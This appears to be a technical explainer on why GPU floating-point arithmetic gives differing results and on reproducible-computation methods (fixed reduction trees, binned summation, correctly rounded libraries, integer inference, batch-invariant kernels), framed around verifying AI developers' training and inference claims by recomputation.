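# Deterministic Computation as a Basis for Verifying AI Training and Inference Claims

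## Checking a computation by running it again

A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may claim that a particular model produced an output, or that a model was trained on a stated dataset with a stated program. Outsiders usually see neither computation. A customer who pays for a large model cannot tell from an answer whether the company used a smaller one, and a regulator cannot identify the training data from a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. One way to check such a claim is a recomputation check, which runs the declared computation again and compares the result with the declared one. This relies on the same program giving the same answer to the same inputs, which often appears not to happen on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI arithmetic.

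The prover runs the computation and makes a claim about it. The verifier, which may be an auditor, a regulator or another state, checks the claim. While it works, the prover records the prompts, outputs and settings of a model that answers requests, or saves copies of the full training state, called checkpoints, of a model in training. It then publishes a commitment to those records, usually a hash, which is a short string that is computed from the data and changes if the data does. After that the prover cannot alter the data, but it can still reveal chosen parts and show that they match the commitment, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes. The verifier picks some records at random, obtains them from the prover, reruns the work and compares the results with the records. The prover must commit before it learns which records will be checked, because otherwise it could do only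 that work honestly and falsify the rest.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the procedure to inference, the use of a finished model. A device on the prover's network lines hashes the traffic, and the verifier stores the hashes. When the verifier picks a hash, the prover looks up the prompts and outputs that produced it, and a separate facility reruns those prompts, rebuilds the network traffic and hashes it. *OVIG* (2026) applies the procedure to training. The prover saves its state at regular intervals and posts a Merkle root, a single hash at the top of a tree of hashes, which lets it reveal one saved state and prove that it belongs to the tree without revealing the others. The verifiers pick intervals at random and rerun them. The task fixes the schedule of data batches in advance, so both sides know what every interval should contain.

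Such schemes assume that the prover will exploit any gap in the monitoring and comply only when it expects the verifier to catch it cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) calls this kind of prover a covert adversary, a term from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. The verifier can leave most of the work unchecked if the risk of detection is high enough to deter cheating.

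Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic alternative that lets a prover show a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. They are still slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists zkLLM, a system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters. These proofs also assume that the computation has one definite result, so they do not solve the problem with GPU arithmetic.

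### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format FP32 has 23 mantissa bits. The 16-bit formats that AI systems often use for speed have fewer, with 10 in FP16 and 7 in BF16. After each operation, the machine rounds the result to a number that the format can hold. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in decimal. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a format with three significant digits rounds it to 1,250 and loses the remaining 3.4.

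Floating-point addition is not associative, so moving the brackets in a sum can change the result even when every step follows the arithmetic standard. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three FP16 values, a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1. The sum (a + b) + c is 1, because a and b cancel. In a + (b + c), the inner sum should be −65503, but FP16 values are 32 apart at that size, so the machine rounds it to −65504, and adding a gives 0. Thinking Machines shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up each time, and got 102 different totals.

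A language model multiplies large matrices, and each entry of the product is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU computes these sums quickly by splitting them into pieces, working on the pieces in parallel and adding the partial results. The reduction order depends on where the GPU splits each sum and the order in which it combines the partial results, and it affects the last bits of the answer.

### Where differing results come from

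Differences in reduction order are the most common reason two runs disagree, and several other sources in the table work by changing this order. In this table and below, a kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. A tensor core is the part of an NVIDIA GPU that multiplies small matrices.

| Source | How it changes the result | Rerun under the same conditions |
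|---|---|---|
| Reduction order | Every addition rounds, so another order leaves other rounding errors | Same bits if the program fixes the order |
| Atomic addition | Parallel threads add to one memory cell in whatever order they arrive | Bits may differ |
| Kernel choice | The software picks kernels by matrix shape, which changes with the number of requests in a batch | Same bits for the same batch size |
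| Library versions | An update brings new kernels, or new rules for choosing among them | Same bits for the same version |
| Fused multiply-add | The compiler merges a multiplication and an addition, which then round once instead of twice | Same bits for the same compiled program |
| Approximated functions | Chips take exponentials and square roots from built-in tables that deviate slightly from correct rounding | Same bits on the same type of chip |
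| Tensor core generation | Each design has its own grouping of products and its own point at which it cuts off low bits | Same bits on the same design |
| Random number streams | The same pseudo-random numbers, drawn in another order, land in other places | Same bits if seed and order of draws match |
| Data order | Training on the same batches in another sequence gives other weights | Same bits for the same schedule |
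| Communication between GPUs | Several GPUs add up partial sums, and their number and arrangement set the order | Same bits if arrangement and method are fixed |
| Hardware faults | A failing circuit returns a wrong value | Bits may differ |

Atomic addition and hardware faults are random in the execution itself. The order of atomic additions depends on which threads are waiting for memory at that moment, on temperature and on clock speed, and nobody records these. Everything else in the table gives a fixed result under given conditions, and looks random only to someone who does not know those conditions.

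Chatbots can answer the same question differently, even with all deliberate randomness switched off, because the load on the server varies. More users at one moment means a larger batch, which can lead the server to use a different kernel that adds numbers in a different order, so the variation looks random to each user. A common explanation instead blames the chance order in which parallel threads finish. But a language model's forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into the next token, typically contains no atomic addition, the operation that would make results depend on that order. When Thinking Machines tested the explanation by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, every result was identical to the last bit.

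Cankaya's experiments support the same conclusion. On unmodified versions of two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when he held constant the GPU model, the software stack, the number format with its kernels, the batch size and the way the work was split across GPUs. Different GPUs of the same model, rented from different cloud companies, also gave identical results. The number of other requests in a batch could change a request's result, but their contents never did. Some models with weights compressed to integers were exceptions. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, gave identical results with one decompression kernel but varied from run to run with another. He found atomic additions in the second kernel's code.

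These effects vary widely in size. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. Spreading a model's layers over one, two or four GPUs changed nothing, because each GPU just passes its finished results to the next.

Cankaya therefore lists what a prover must record for a bit-exact rerun of inference, one that matches the original in every bit: the GPU model, the exact weights, the division of work among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each forward pass. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per pass. If inference uses random sampling, the verifier also needs the seed of the random number generator. The serving program SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request for this purpose, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang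 and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

The list covers inference only. Training also computes gradients, the directions in which to adjust the weights, and some common kernels for that step do use atomics. Deterministic replacements exist, but they are slower for some operations.

### Determinism, batch invariance and cross-hardware reproducibility

The word "reproducible" is often used for three different properties. Determinism means that the same program, run on the same hardware and software with the same inputs, always returns the same bits. Batch invariance means that a request's output is the same, bit for bit, regardless of which other requests the machine processes with it. Cross-hardware reproducibility means that different kinds of processor return the same bits for the same computation. It requires determinism, since a processor whose output changed between runs could not always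 match another's. Otherwise, having one of these properties does not guarantee having another.

A short program from Thinking Machines shows that a computation can be deterministic without being batch-invariant. It multiplies a single row by a matrix, then multiplies a batch of 2,048 rows, starting with that same row, by the same matrix, and compares the two results for the first row. They differ by as much as 1,669, which is large because individual terms in the sums reach a million and mostly cancel. Running the program again gives the same difference, so the computation is deterministic even though the row's result depends on the batch it is in.

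Batch invariance does not guarantee determinism. A kernel that sums each request's values separately using atomic additions can return different bits on each run, even if the request is always alone in its batch.

Run-to-run determinism and batch invariance don't guarantee the same result on a different chip. Badash and colleagues multiply two vectors of four FP16 numbers and get 0 on the tensor cores of an NVIDIA L40S and 0.0020 on those of an A100. Each GPU gives the same answer every time. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the order in which software combines partial sums, but it can't change the order inside a tensor core, which the hardware sets. Conversely, a program could use only operations that all processors round alike and still choose its reduction order by batch size. Its output could then differ between a batch of eight and a batch of nine, though every chip would return the same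 bits for each batch size.

Software makers therefore limit their guarantees. NVIDIA lets programmers choose among three settings for sums in one of its libraries: no guarantee, the same bits on each run on one GPU, or the same bits on different GPUs. The last setting uses a summation method from scientific computing and takes 20 to 30 percent longer on large inputs. For matrix multiplication, the manual for NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026) guarantees identical bits only within one version of the toolkit and on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processor blocks. That guarantee does not hold when a program runs several streams of work on the GPU at once, because the library may then use different internal methods. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual for the most widely used AI programming framework, does not guarantee complete reproducibility across releases or platforms,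 even with identical seeds.

Changing only the number format can make a rerun produce different output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tested a small model on one GPU, with one request at a time. Repeated runs matched exactly within BF16 and within FP16, but the two formats produced different text. A declaration that omits the number format is therefore incomplete.

### From rounding errors to different answers

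In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how these errors in the last digits affect the text a model produces. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so no deliberate randomness remained. Each model worked through each problem set in 12 configurations: two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran every configuration in three number formats.

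The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B showed the largest swing in accuracy. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Format | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | MATH500 problems with diverging outputs | Average position of the first differing token, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 99.6% | 65 |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 86.0% | 395 |
| FP32 | 0 | 5.8% | 1,826 |

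A standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 configurations means that the best configuration must have solved at least six more of the 30 problems than the worst, with the same weights and prompts. The length of answers to the same problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. AIME'24 is a small set, and on MATH500 the accuracy of the same model in BF16 varied by only about one point. The outputs still diverged on nearly every MATH500 problem, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled. The two models without long reasoning varied less on AIME'24, with standard deviations below two points.

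Runs diverge when rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, so the model output "know". In another configuration, "have" got 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so the model output "have". Each run then continues from a different text, and how much they differ no longer depends on rounding.

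Doing all the arithmetic in FP32 makes such flips rare but takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, though up to 3.4 percent of outputs still diverged. Higher precision makes disagreement less frequent but doesn't remove its cause, the changing order of addition.

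The BF16 row is the discouraging one for a verifier. If the verifier reruns a prompt on another configuration and compares the texts, an honest prover will fail almost every time. The verifier therefore learns almost nothing from a mismatch, and a dishonest prover can attribute it to rounding.

### How many records to check

Suppose that the comparison does work, so that true records match and false ones do not. If a share p of the records is false, one record drawn at random is true with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws are all true with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

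P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya calculates that if a prover falsifies 0.1 percent of its records, checking a sample of 3,200 will catch it with probability 0.96. Recomputation is practical only because the required sample does not grow with the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A verifier can use the same sample size for a company that answers a billion requests as for one that answers a million.

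Sampling is less effective when false records are rare. If 0.01 percent of records are false, the same 3,200 draws find one only about 27 percent of the time, and it takes 32,000 draws to get back to 96 percent. If a single record in a million is false, 3,200 draws find it about 0.3 percent of the time. Sampling is therefore suited to checking claims about the bulk of a prover's work, but it is nearly useless for detecting a single false record, even a crucial one.

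The chance of catching false records also depends on how the verifier samples them. Cankaya's 3,200 records are 50 batches of 64 requests each, which is convenient because a bit-exact rerun may need the whole batch anyway. The 0.96 probability of detection applies when false records are scattered independently of the batches. If the prover instead groups its false records into whole batches, the verifier has only 50 draws, and with 0.1 percent of batches false, it catches the prover less than 5 percent of the time.

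True records can also produce mismatches. If unrecorded conditions changed the bits of one true record in a hundred, a sample of 3,200 would contain about 32 of these false alarms and about three real mismatches, and the verifier would have to investigate them all. The verifier can prevent the false alarms by having the prover record the conditions or use kernels that do not depend on them. Alternatively, it can use a tolerance check that accepts small differences, but some false records could then pass.

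### What a match establishes

A match shows that running the declared program on the declared inputs produces the declared result. This means that a customer's answer is the one the named model gives to that prompt, or that the declared data and code lead from one training checkpoint to the next.

A successful rerun does not show that the prover ran nothing else. A developer could train a second, undeclared model on half of its GPUs, keep no records of it, and pass every check on the other half. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* argues that if enough of the declared work checks out, the cluster would not have had the time or spare computing power for hidden work. Rerunning the work cannot establish the facts this argument depends on. The verifier must know how many chips the prover has, see all the traffic, and know how fast the declared work could have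 run, because a prover that uses faster software than it admits to could use the saved time for hidden work.

Rounding can help a verifier detect unreported requests. If a prover adds one to a batch, the batch size changes. With ordinary kernels, this may change the bits of the declared outputs, in which case a bit-exact rerun of the declared batch will not match. Cankaya points out that batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence from the outputs.

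## Reproducible arithmetic from scientific computing

Scientists who simulate molecules or buildings found before AI developers did that the same sum can give different results on different runs. Their programs divide long sums among many processors, and the number of processors can differ between runs. Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen (2020), in *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, add that a scheduler may assign the work differently, or that the data may start at a different memory address, which changes how a single processor groups the numbers. Each of these changes alters the reduction order and therefore the last digits of the result.

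Programmers struggle to find bugs they cannot reproduce, and a scientist who sees a rare event in a simulation may want to rerun the simulation to study the event more closely. Some parallel programs compute the same quantity on several processors and assume that the copies agree, so a difference in the last bit can make two processors take different branches of the code. Ahrens and colleagues also mention contracts that require several parties to accept one result, such as a simulation of whether a proposed building would survive an earthquake. Those parties are in a similar position to a prover and a verifier.

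Sums that vary between runs also make tests unreliable. The quantum chemistry program CP2K's tests allow an error of only 10⁻¹⁴ in quantities such as energy. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled a million random double-precision numbers and found that the sum changed by as much as 4 × 10⁻¹³. A correct program can therefore fail a strict test, but loosening the test may let a real bug through. The researchers also cite work on a Cray supercomputer in which the errors of an iterative solver approached or exceeded 20 percent after six or seven iterations. They write that such variation has hindered the release of reproducible commercial software in medical diagnostics and autonomous driving.

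Numerical programmers developed several remedies, which can be compared using one small sum. In decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, the next number after 1000 is 1010. The exact value of 1000 + 4 + 4 is 1008. Adding from left to right gives 1000, because each 4 is lost when 1004 rounds to 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

### Fixing the order of addition

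The simplest remedy is to prescribe a reduction tree, which specifies the order in which the program adds numbers and combines partial results. With rounding to three significant digits after each addition, (1000 + 4) + 4 always gives 1000 and 1000 + (4 + 4) always gives 1010. Both are reproducible, but a verifier that uses one tree cannot confirm a result from the other, so the prover has to declare the tree as well as the formula.

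A machine can add numbers in a fixed order and still do many of the additions at the same time. A balanced tree adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the pair totals in pairs, and so on. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, point out that every tree over n numbers needs n − 1 additions, but in a balanced tree the longest chain of additions that must wait for one another is only log₂ n, rounded up. For a million numbers that is 20 steps, compared with 999,999 when adding from left to right. The tree has to be based on the positions of the numbers in the data, because a tree based on threads changes when the number of threads changes. Yang and colleagues built balanced trees of this kind into the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, and 19 of their 27 test kernels ran within 10 percent of the speed of the unordered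 version, or faster.

Intel offers the same idea as a setting in its mathematical library, called conditional numerical reproducibility. In *Obtaining Numerically Reproducible Results* (2025), Intel promises the same bits from run to run if all calls come from the same executable and the number of threads stays constant. In the small example, one thread adding from the left always gets 1000, while two threads, one holding the 1000 and the other the two 4s, always get 1010.

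The library normally picks different code for different processors, so a user who wants the same bits on an old and a new processor must also restrict it to code that both can run. Intel's *Reproducibility Conditions* (2025) describes a strict mode that allows the number of threads to change, but only for a few matrix routines and two families of processor instructions. On Intel's GPUs, the guarantee covers matrix routines on devices with the same product name.

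Intel puts the slowdown at 10 to 20 percent, and at more than half in some cases where the user restricts the code path. *Reproducible and Accurate Matrix*, a paper from the developers of the rival library ExBLAS, reports larger slowdowns, with Intel's reproducible summation running 85 to 93 percent slower than its ordinary one on large arrays and its reproducible matrix multiplication taking roughly three to four times as long. The slowdown evidently depends heavily on the routine, and perhaps on the version. The conditions are manageable in an audit, since a prover can hand over its executable and declare its thread count, but the verifier then needs matching equipment.

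### What it costs to replace atomic additions

On GPUs, the obvious obstacle to a fixed order is atomic addition, where the order of arrival decides the order of the sum. Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured what programs lose by giving it up. They compared each result f_ND of a non-deterministic sum with the result f_D of a fixed-order version and defined the variation as

V = 1 − |f_ND / f_D|,

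which is zero when the two are identical. For arrays they counted the share of entries that differed and averaged the relative size of the differences.

They then timed several ways of adding about 4.2 million double-precision numbers. The times below are for 100 such sums.

| GPU | Atomic addition for every number | Trees within blocks, atomic addition for block totals | Fastest version with a fixed order |
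|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 872 ms | 6.46 ms | 6.47 ms |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 739 ms | 3.02 ms | 3.16 ms |
| AMD MI250X | Not tested | 6.39 ms | 6.28 ms |

Sending every number through an atomic addition is over a hundred times slower, because the threads must update one memory location in turn. Using atomics only for the block totals saves at most 4.5 percent of the time, and none on the AMD chip. Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that programmers have no reason to use atomics for a plain sum.

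They also summed each of 100 arrays of a million numbers 10,000 times to see how the results varied. The variation followed a bell curve when atomic additions combined only the block totals, but not in a similar experiment where every number went through an atomic addition. A tolerance check therefore can't assume that rounding differences are Gaussian noise for every kernel.

Other operations slow down much more when made deterministic. PyTorch's index_add adds each row of one array to a row of another chosen by a list of indices, and many rows may be added to the same one. On an NVIDIA H100, it took 12.8 microseconds with atomics and 161 in the deterministic version without them. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues asked for a deterministic result from a related operation, scatter_reduce, PyTorch returned an error. They warn that PyTorch's documentation on determinism may be incomplete or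 wrong.

To test the effect on a trained model, the researchers trained GraphSAGE, a neural network that learns from links between items, to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects with the help of the citations between them. They repeated the training 1,000 times from identical inputs, with index_add as the only source of variation. After ten passes through the data, all 1,000 models had different weights, although their losses, the measure of error that training reduces, were similar. Using the deterministic operation in both training and inference removed these differences and increased training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

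A verifier that replayed a run that used atomic operations would have rejected an honest developer every time. The similar losses would not have shown that the developer was honest, since a model trained differently could also reach a similar loss. The 2.7-times slowdown is less informative about language models, because this small network spends much of its time on the operation whose deterministic version is slower.

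Shanmugavelu and colleagues also used a chip from the company Groq to run the trained network, but not to train it. The chip's compiler schedules every clock cycle in advance, and the chip has no non-deterministic mode. A single inference took 0.066 milliseconds, compared with 2.17 milliseconds on the H100 with atomics.

### Exact accumulators

A fixed order works only if everyone follows it. An exact accumulator makes the order irrelevant by postponing all rounding to the end. The usual design, named after the mathematician Ulrich Kulisch, is a very long fixed-point number with a place for every digit that any term could contain. In the example, it holds 1000, then 1004, then 1008, and rounds once to 1010. If the 4s come first, it holds 4, then 8, then 1008, and rounds to the same answer. Neal (2015), in *Fast Exact Summation Using Small and Large Superaccumulators*, gives two fast methods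 of this type and notes that parallel and serial programs then automatically give the same result.

The drawback is the accumulator's length. The smallest positive double-precision number is 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ and the largest is just under 2¹⁰²⁴, so an accumulator that covers them all needs 1,074 + 1,024 = 2,098 bits. Products of two such numbers cover twice that range, so an accumulator for sums of products needs 4,288 bits, including room for carries. That is 67 machine words, compared with one for an ordinary running total. Fast matrix multiplication keeps many running totals at once in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, and too few totals of this size fit there to be useful.

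ExBLAS reduces overhead by using the long Kulisch accumulator as rarely as possible. (BLAS, or Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, is the standard set of routines for vectors and matrices.) *Reproducible LU* (Iakymchuk, 2016) describes a five-level method built on floating-point expansions, which are short lists of ordinary numbers whose sum is exactly the value represented. With each addition, the program also computes and keeps the exact rounding error. In arithmetic with three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1000 gives 1000 with 4 left over. Adding another 4 leaves another 4, and the leftovers add up to 8. The list (1000, 8) then rounds to 1010. This works well when the terms are fairly close in size, and the Kulisch accumulator stores whatever the list cannot hold.

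The ExBLAS developers found their method about as fast as Intel's ordinary summation for long sums, probably because the processor spends most of that time waiting for data. Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, so the extra arithmetic slows it down. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, cite a slowdown of up to 16 times for matrix multiplication.

### Binned summation

A sum can be inexact and still not depend on the order of addition. Demmel and Nguyen used this fact in *Fast Reproducible Floating-Point Summation* (2013) to propose a technique that takes less computation than exact summation. They developed it further in *Parallel Reproducible Summation* (2015) and later worked it out in full with Ahrens. The ReproBLAS library uses this technique.

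The method divides the whole range of number sizes into fixed bins and splits every term at the bin borders. In the example, one bin holds thousands and hundreds, and the next holds tens and ones. The 1000 contributes 1000 to the upper bin and nothing to the lower one, and each 4 contributes 4 to the lower bin. The bins end up with 1000 and 8 regardless of the order in which the terms are added. Each bin is narrower than the number format (here, two digits rather than three), which leaves room for carries, so additions within a bin are exact. The program combines the bins only at the end, when 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

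The saving comes from keeping only the few highest non-empty bins. If the program kept one bin in the example, it would return 1000, again in every order. When a later term is too large for the existing bins, the program opens a higher bin and drops the lowest. The largest term alone determines which bins are kept, so its position in the order does not affect the result. Two processors can also work separately and merge their bins afterwards.

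The standard accumulator of Ahrens and colleagues takes six words, against the 33 that a full 2,098-bit accumulator would need. Each number costs about nine floating-point and three bitwise operations, compared with one addition in an ordinary sum. In double precision, the error for n numbers x_j with exact sum S stays below

n · 2⁻⁸⁰ · max|x_j| + 7 · 2⁻⁵³ · |S|.

The corresponding error bound for ordinary left-to-right addition is n² · 2⁻⁵³ · max|x_j|, so the reproducible sum is also usually more accurate.

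Ahrens and colleagues also dealt with overflow, which can depend on the order of addition. If X is more than half the largest number the format can hold, adding X, X, 1, −X and −X in different orders can yield plus infinity, minus infinity, "not a number", 0 or the correct answer, 1. Their accumulator scales the top bin so that nothing overflows before the final rounding.

Rhyner and colleagues list ReproBLAS as running only on CPUs and, citing earlier work, report that it takes 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as non-reproducible code. NVIDIA's setting for producing identical sums on different GPUs uses the same kind of binning. Ahrens and colleagues do not guarantee that a whole program will give the same answer on another machine, where the compiler and mathematical functions may also differ.

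### Correctly rounded functions and RepDL

Suppose two machines agree on the sum 1010 and then take its natural logarithm, which is 6.9177. A library that allows errors of up to one unit in the last digit may return either 6.91 or 6.92. A correctly rounded library must return the representable number nearest to the true value, which is 6.92. The floating-point standard recommends correct rounding for logarithms and exponentials but does not require it, and the standard GNU and Intel libraries return different logarithms for some inputs.

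RepDL, a library from Microsoft Research, combines correctly rounded functions with fixed orders of addition to make deep learning reproducible on different processors (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025). It takes the functions from correctly rounded mathematical libraries or computes them with extra precision before rounding. It also fixes the formula for each step. Batch normalization, for example, subtracts a mean from x, divides by a standard deviation and multiplies by a weight w. A program may do these steps in that order, or it may divide w by the standard deviation beforehand and multiply by the result. These algebraically equal versions round differently, so RepDL gives each its own function name. It also switches off compiler options that would rearrange the arithmetic.

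Xie and colleagues judged the order-independent summation methods "too inefficient for deep learning tasks". RepDL adds from left to right by default and offers pairwise addition as an alternative. In the small example, its default always returns 1000, which is the less accurate answer. Left-to-right addition would be slow for one long sum, but a neural network has many sums to do at once. One layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 requires 802,816 separate sums for a single picture, while an NVIDIA A100 has 6,912 ordinary cores. Every core therefore stays busy even though each works through its sum in order.

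Fixed order is the method that deep learning has adopted most widely. The RepOps library behind *OPEN-1B* (2026), a public training run, uses it to get the same bits from processors of different makes, and DeepSeek-V4's training code replaces atomic additions with separate buffers that it sums in a fixed order. RepDL supports only FP32, which is a serious limitation. Xie and colleagues call its slowdown relative to ordinary libraries mild, without giving figures, but a developer who now trains in BF16 would also have to switch to FP32, which doubles the memory for each number and gives up the much faster BF16 arithmetic of tensor cores.

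### Integer arithmetic

Integer addition needs no rounding. The sum 1000 + 4 + 4 is 1008 in every order, provided the register is wide enough. Even if the total overflows and wraps around, the order makes no difference. Rounding happens earlier, when the program converts other numbers into integers. A program that counts in tens would round each 4 to 0 and always return 1000. The choice of unit therefore affects the result's accuracy but not its reproducibility.

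Many developers already convert models to 8-bit integers to save memory and time. On ARM processors, which most phones use, this also stops the output from depending on which kernel the software selects, according to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026).

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes tritify, a program that runs entire models without floating-point arithmetic. It stores weights as integers of about 19 bits and adds products in 64-bit registers, after a check that the totals cannot overflow. It looks up exponentials in precomputed tables and computes square roots with an integer algorithm. Karim stresses that avoiding floating point is not enough to guarantee identical bits. The program must also fix the width of every integer, the rounding rule, the treatment of overflow and the order of the steps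 that round.

A language model with half a billion parameters produced outputs with the same hash on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor. Karim also split GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, across three machines, none of which could hold it in memory alone. At every layer, the hash matched the one from a single machine that read the model from disk piece by piece. The evidence for GPUs is weaker because Karim compared a GPU with a CPU on one matrix multiplication rather than on a whole model.

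The method is slow. Processing 512 tokens with the small model took 11.4 seconds even with Karim's fastest code. Its answers also differ slightly from the original model's, and it ranked a different token first at 3 of the 512 positions. A verifier therefore cannot use it to check text that a prover generated with the ordinary floating-point model. The prover would have to serve the integer version to its customers from the start. Karim leaves a guarantee against a dishonest server to future work.

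### Why tensor cores rarely add exactly

Most of the arithmetic in a large model takes place in Nvidia's tensor cores or other manufacturers' matrix units. These usually add products in FP32, which has 24 significant bits, and software cannot widen the accumulator inside the unit. Manufacturers also round differently. MXFP4, for example, is a format that stores each number in four bits, with a shared scale for each block of 32. Its specification lets the chip maker choose the precision, rounding and order of the additions, so two chips can both follow it and return different bits.

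A program can avoid the problem by adding exactly outside the matrix unit, but it then loses the unit's speed. The Ozaki scheme instead splits each input into 8-bit integers and uses the GPU's integer matrix unit to multiply the pieces exactly. Yang and colleagues estimate that this scheme, like long accumulators, takes several times as much work.

With very small formats, the ordinary FP32 accumulator is often exact already, and CertiSum, the method of Rhyner and colleagues, exploits this. An accumulator with three decimal digits can count in ones up to 999 without rounding. For 900 + 4 + 4 the total is 908, so no order of addition can cause an error. For 1000 + 4 + 4 it is 1008, and the guarantee fails. Negative terms could cancel in the total and hide a large intermediate result, so the test uses absolute values. CertiSum writes each MXFP4 input as an integer, a_k or b_k, times a common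 unit and checks whether

Σ |a_k · b_k| < 2²⁴.

If this holds, and the numbers stay within FP32's range of exponents, then every partial sum is exact. An MXFP4 value is at most 12 units, so a product is at most 144, and over 116,000 products fit if all blocks have the same scale. Fewer fit when the scales differ. Computing this sum for every output would take as much computation as the multiplication, so CertiSum collects a few statistics for each row of the matrices and derives an upper bound from them. It keeps the outputs that pass and recomputes the others exactly.

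In an experiment with a model of 8 billion parameters, 24 bits were enough for 99.2 percent of the outputs of matrix multiplications. CertiSum does not test whether 24 bits are enough in attention and in most weight gradients, where the test would rarely succeed. It uses exact kernels there instead, and these account for 46 to 68 percent of the matrix arithmetic in a training step. On the larger inputs that Rhyner and colleagues tried, training steps took 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer than with ordinary MXFP4. Training for 200 steps gave the same bits on AMD and NVIDIA chips. The 24-bit shortcut depends on a format as small as MXFP4, because a product of two BF16 numbers can already fill 16 of the 24 bits, which leaves eight for carries and for all differences in scale.

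## Repeatable GPU kernels in serving and training

In September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines traced the variation in language models' answers mainly to changing server load. To measure the variation, they sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

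### How batch size changes the sums

A GPU contains many processor blocks (114 on one version of NVIDIA's H100), and a kernel is fast only if it keeps most of them busy. With a large batch, each block can take its own rows of data and compute their sums from start to finish. A small batch may have fewer rows than the GPU has blocks, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several blocks and adds the partial results at the end, which changes the rounding.

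The simplest case is normalization, which rescales each token's values by their typical size. A batch-invariant kernel assigns each token's row of values to a single block at every batch size. Some blocks are idle when the batch is small, but small jobs finish quickly.

In matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to one block. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, so nearly half of an H100's blocks would be idle. A technique called split-K uses the idle blocks by dividing each sum along K, the dimension over which the multiplication adds. With small batches, the fastest kernels may also use a different tensor core instruction, or no tensor cores, and each choice can have its own internal order of addition. Thinking Machines avoids both problems by compiling one configuration and using it for every batch size. Language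 models seldom need split-K, because one side of the output is as wide as the model and usually provides enough tiles.

Attention, the operation through which each token draws on earlier ones, is harder to make repeatable. The serving engine stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token in a KV cache. While the model generates text, each request has only one new token at a time, so one block would take too long to sum over the cache of a long text. Fast kernels therefore use split-KV, which cuts the cache into enough parts to keep the GPU busy. A cache of 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250 at one load and two parts of 500 at another. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the parts instead of their number, so the same cache always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232.

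How the engine handles a single request can also change the order of additions. Suppose an attention kernel processes tokens in groups of 32. A text of 128 tokens fills four groups. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel processes the other 48 separately, it needs three groups for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines' version writes the new tokens into the cache first, so the kernel always processes one continuous list.

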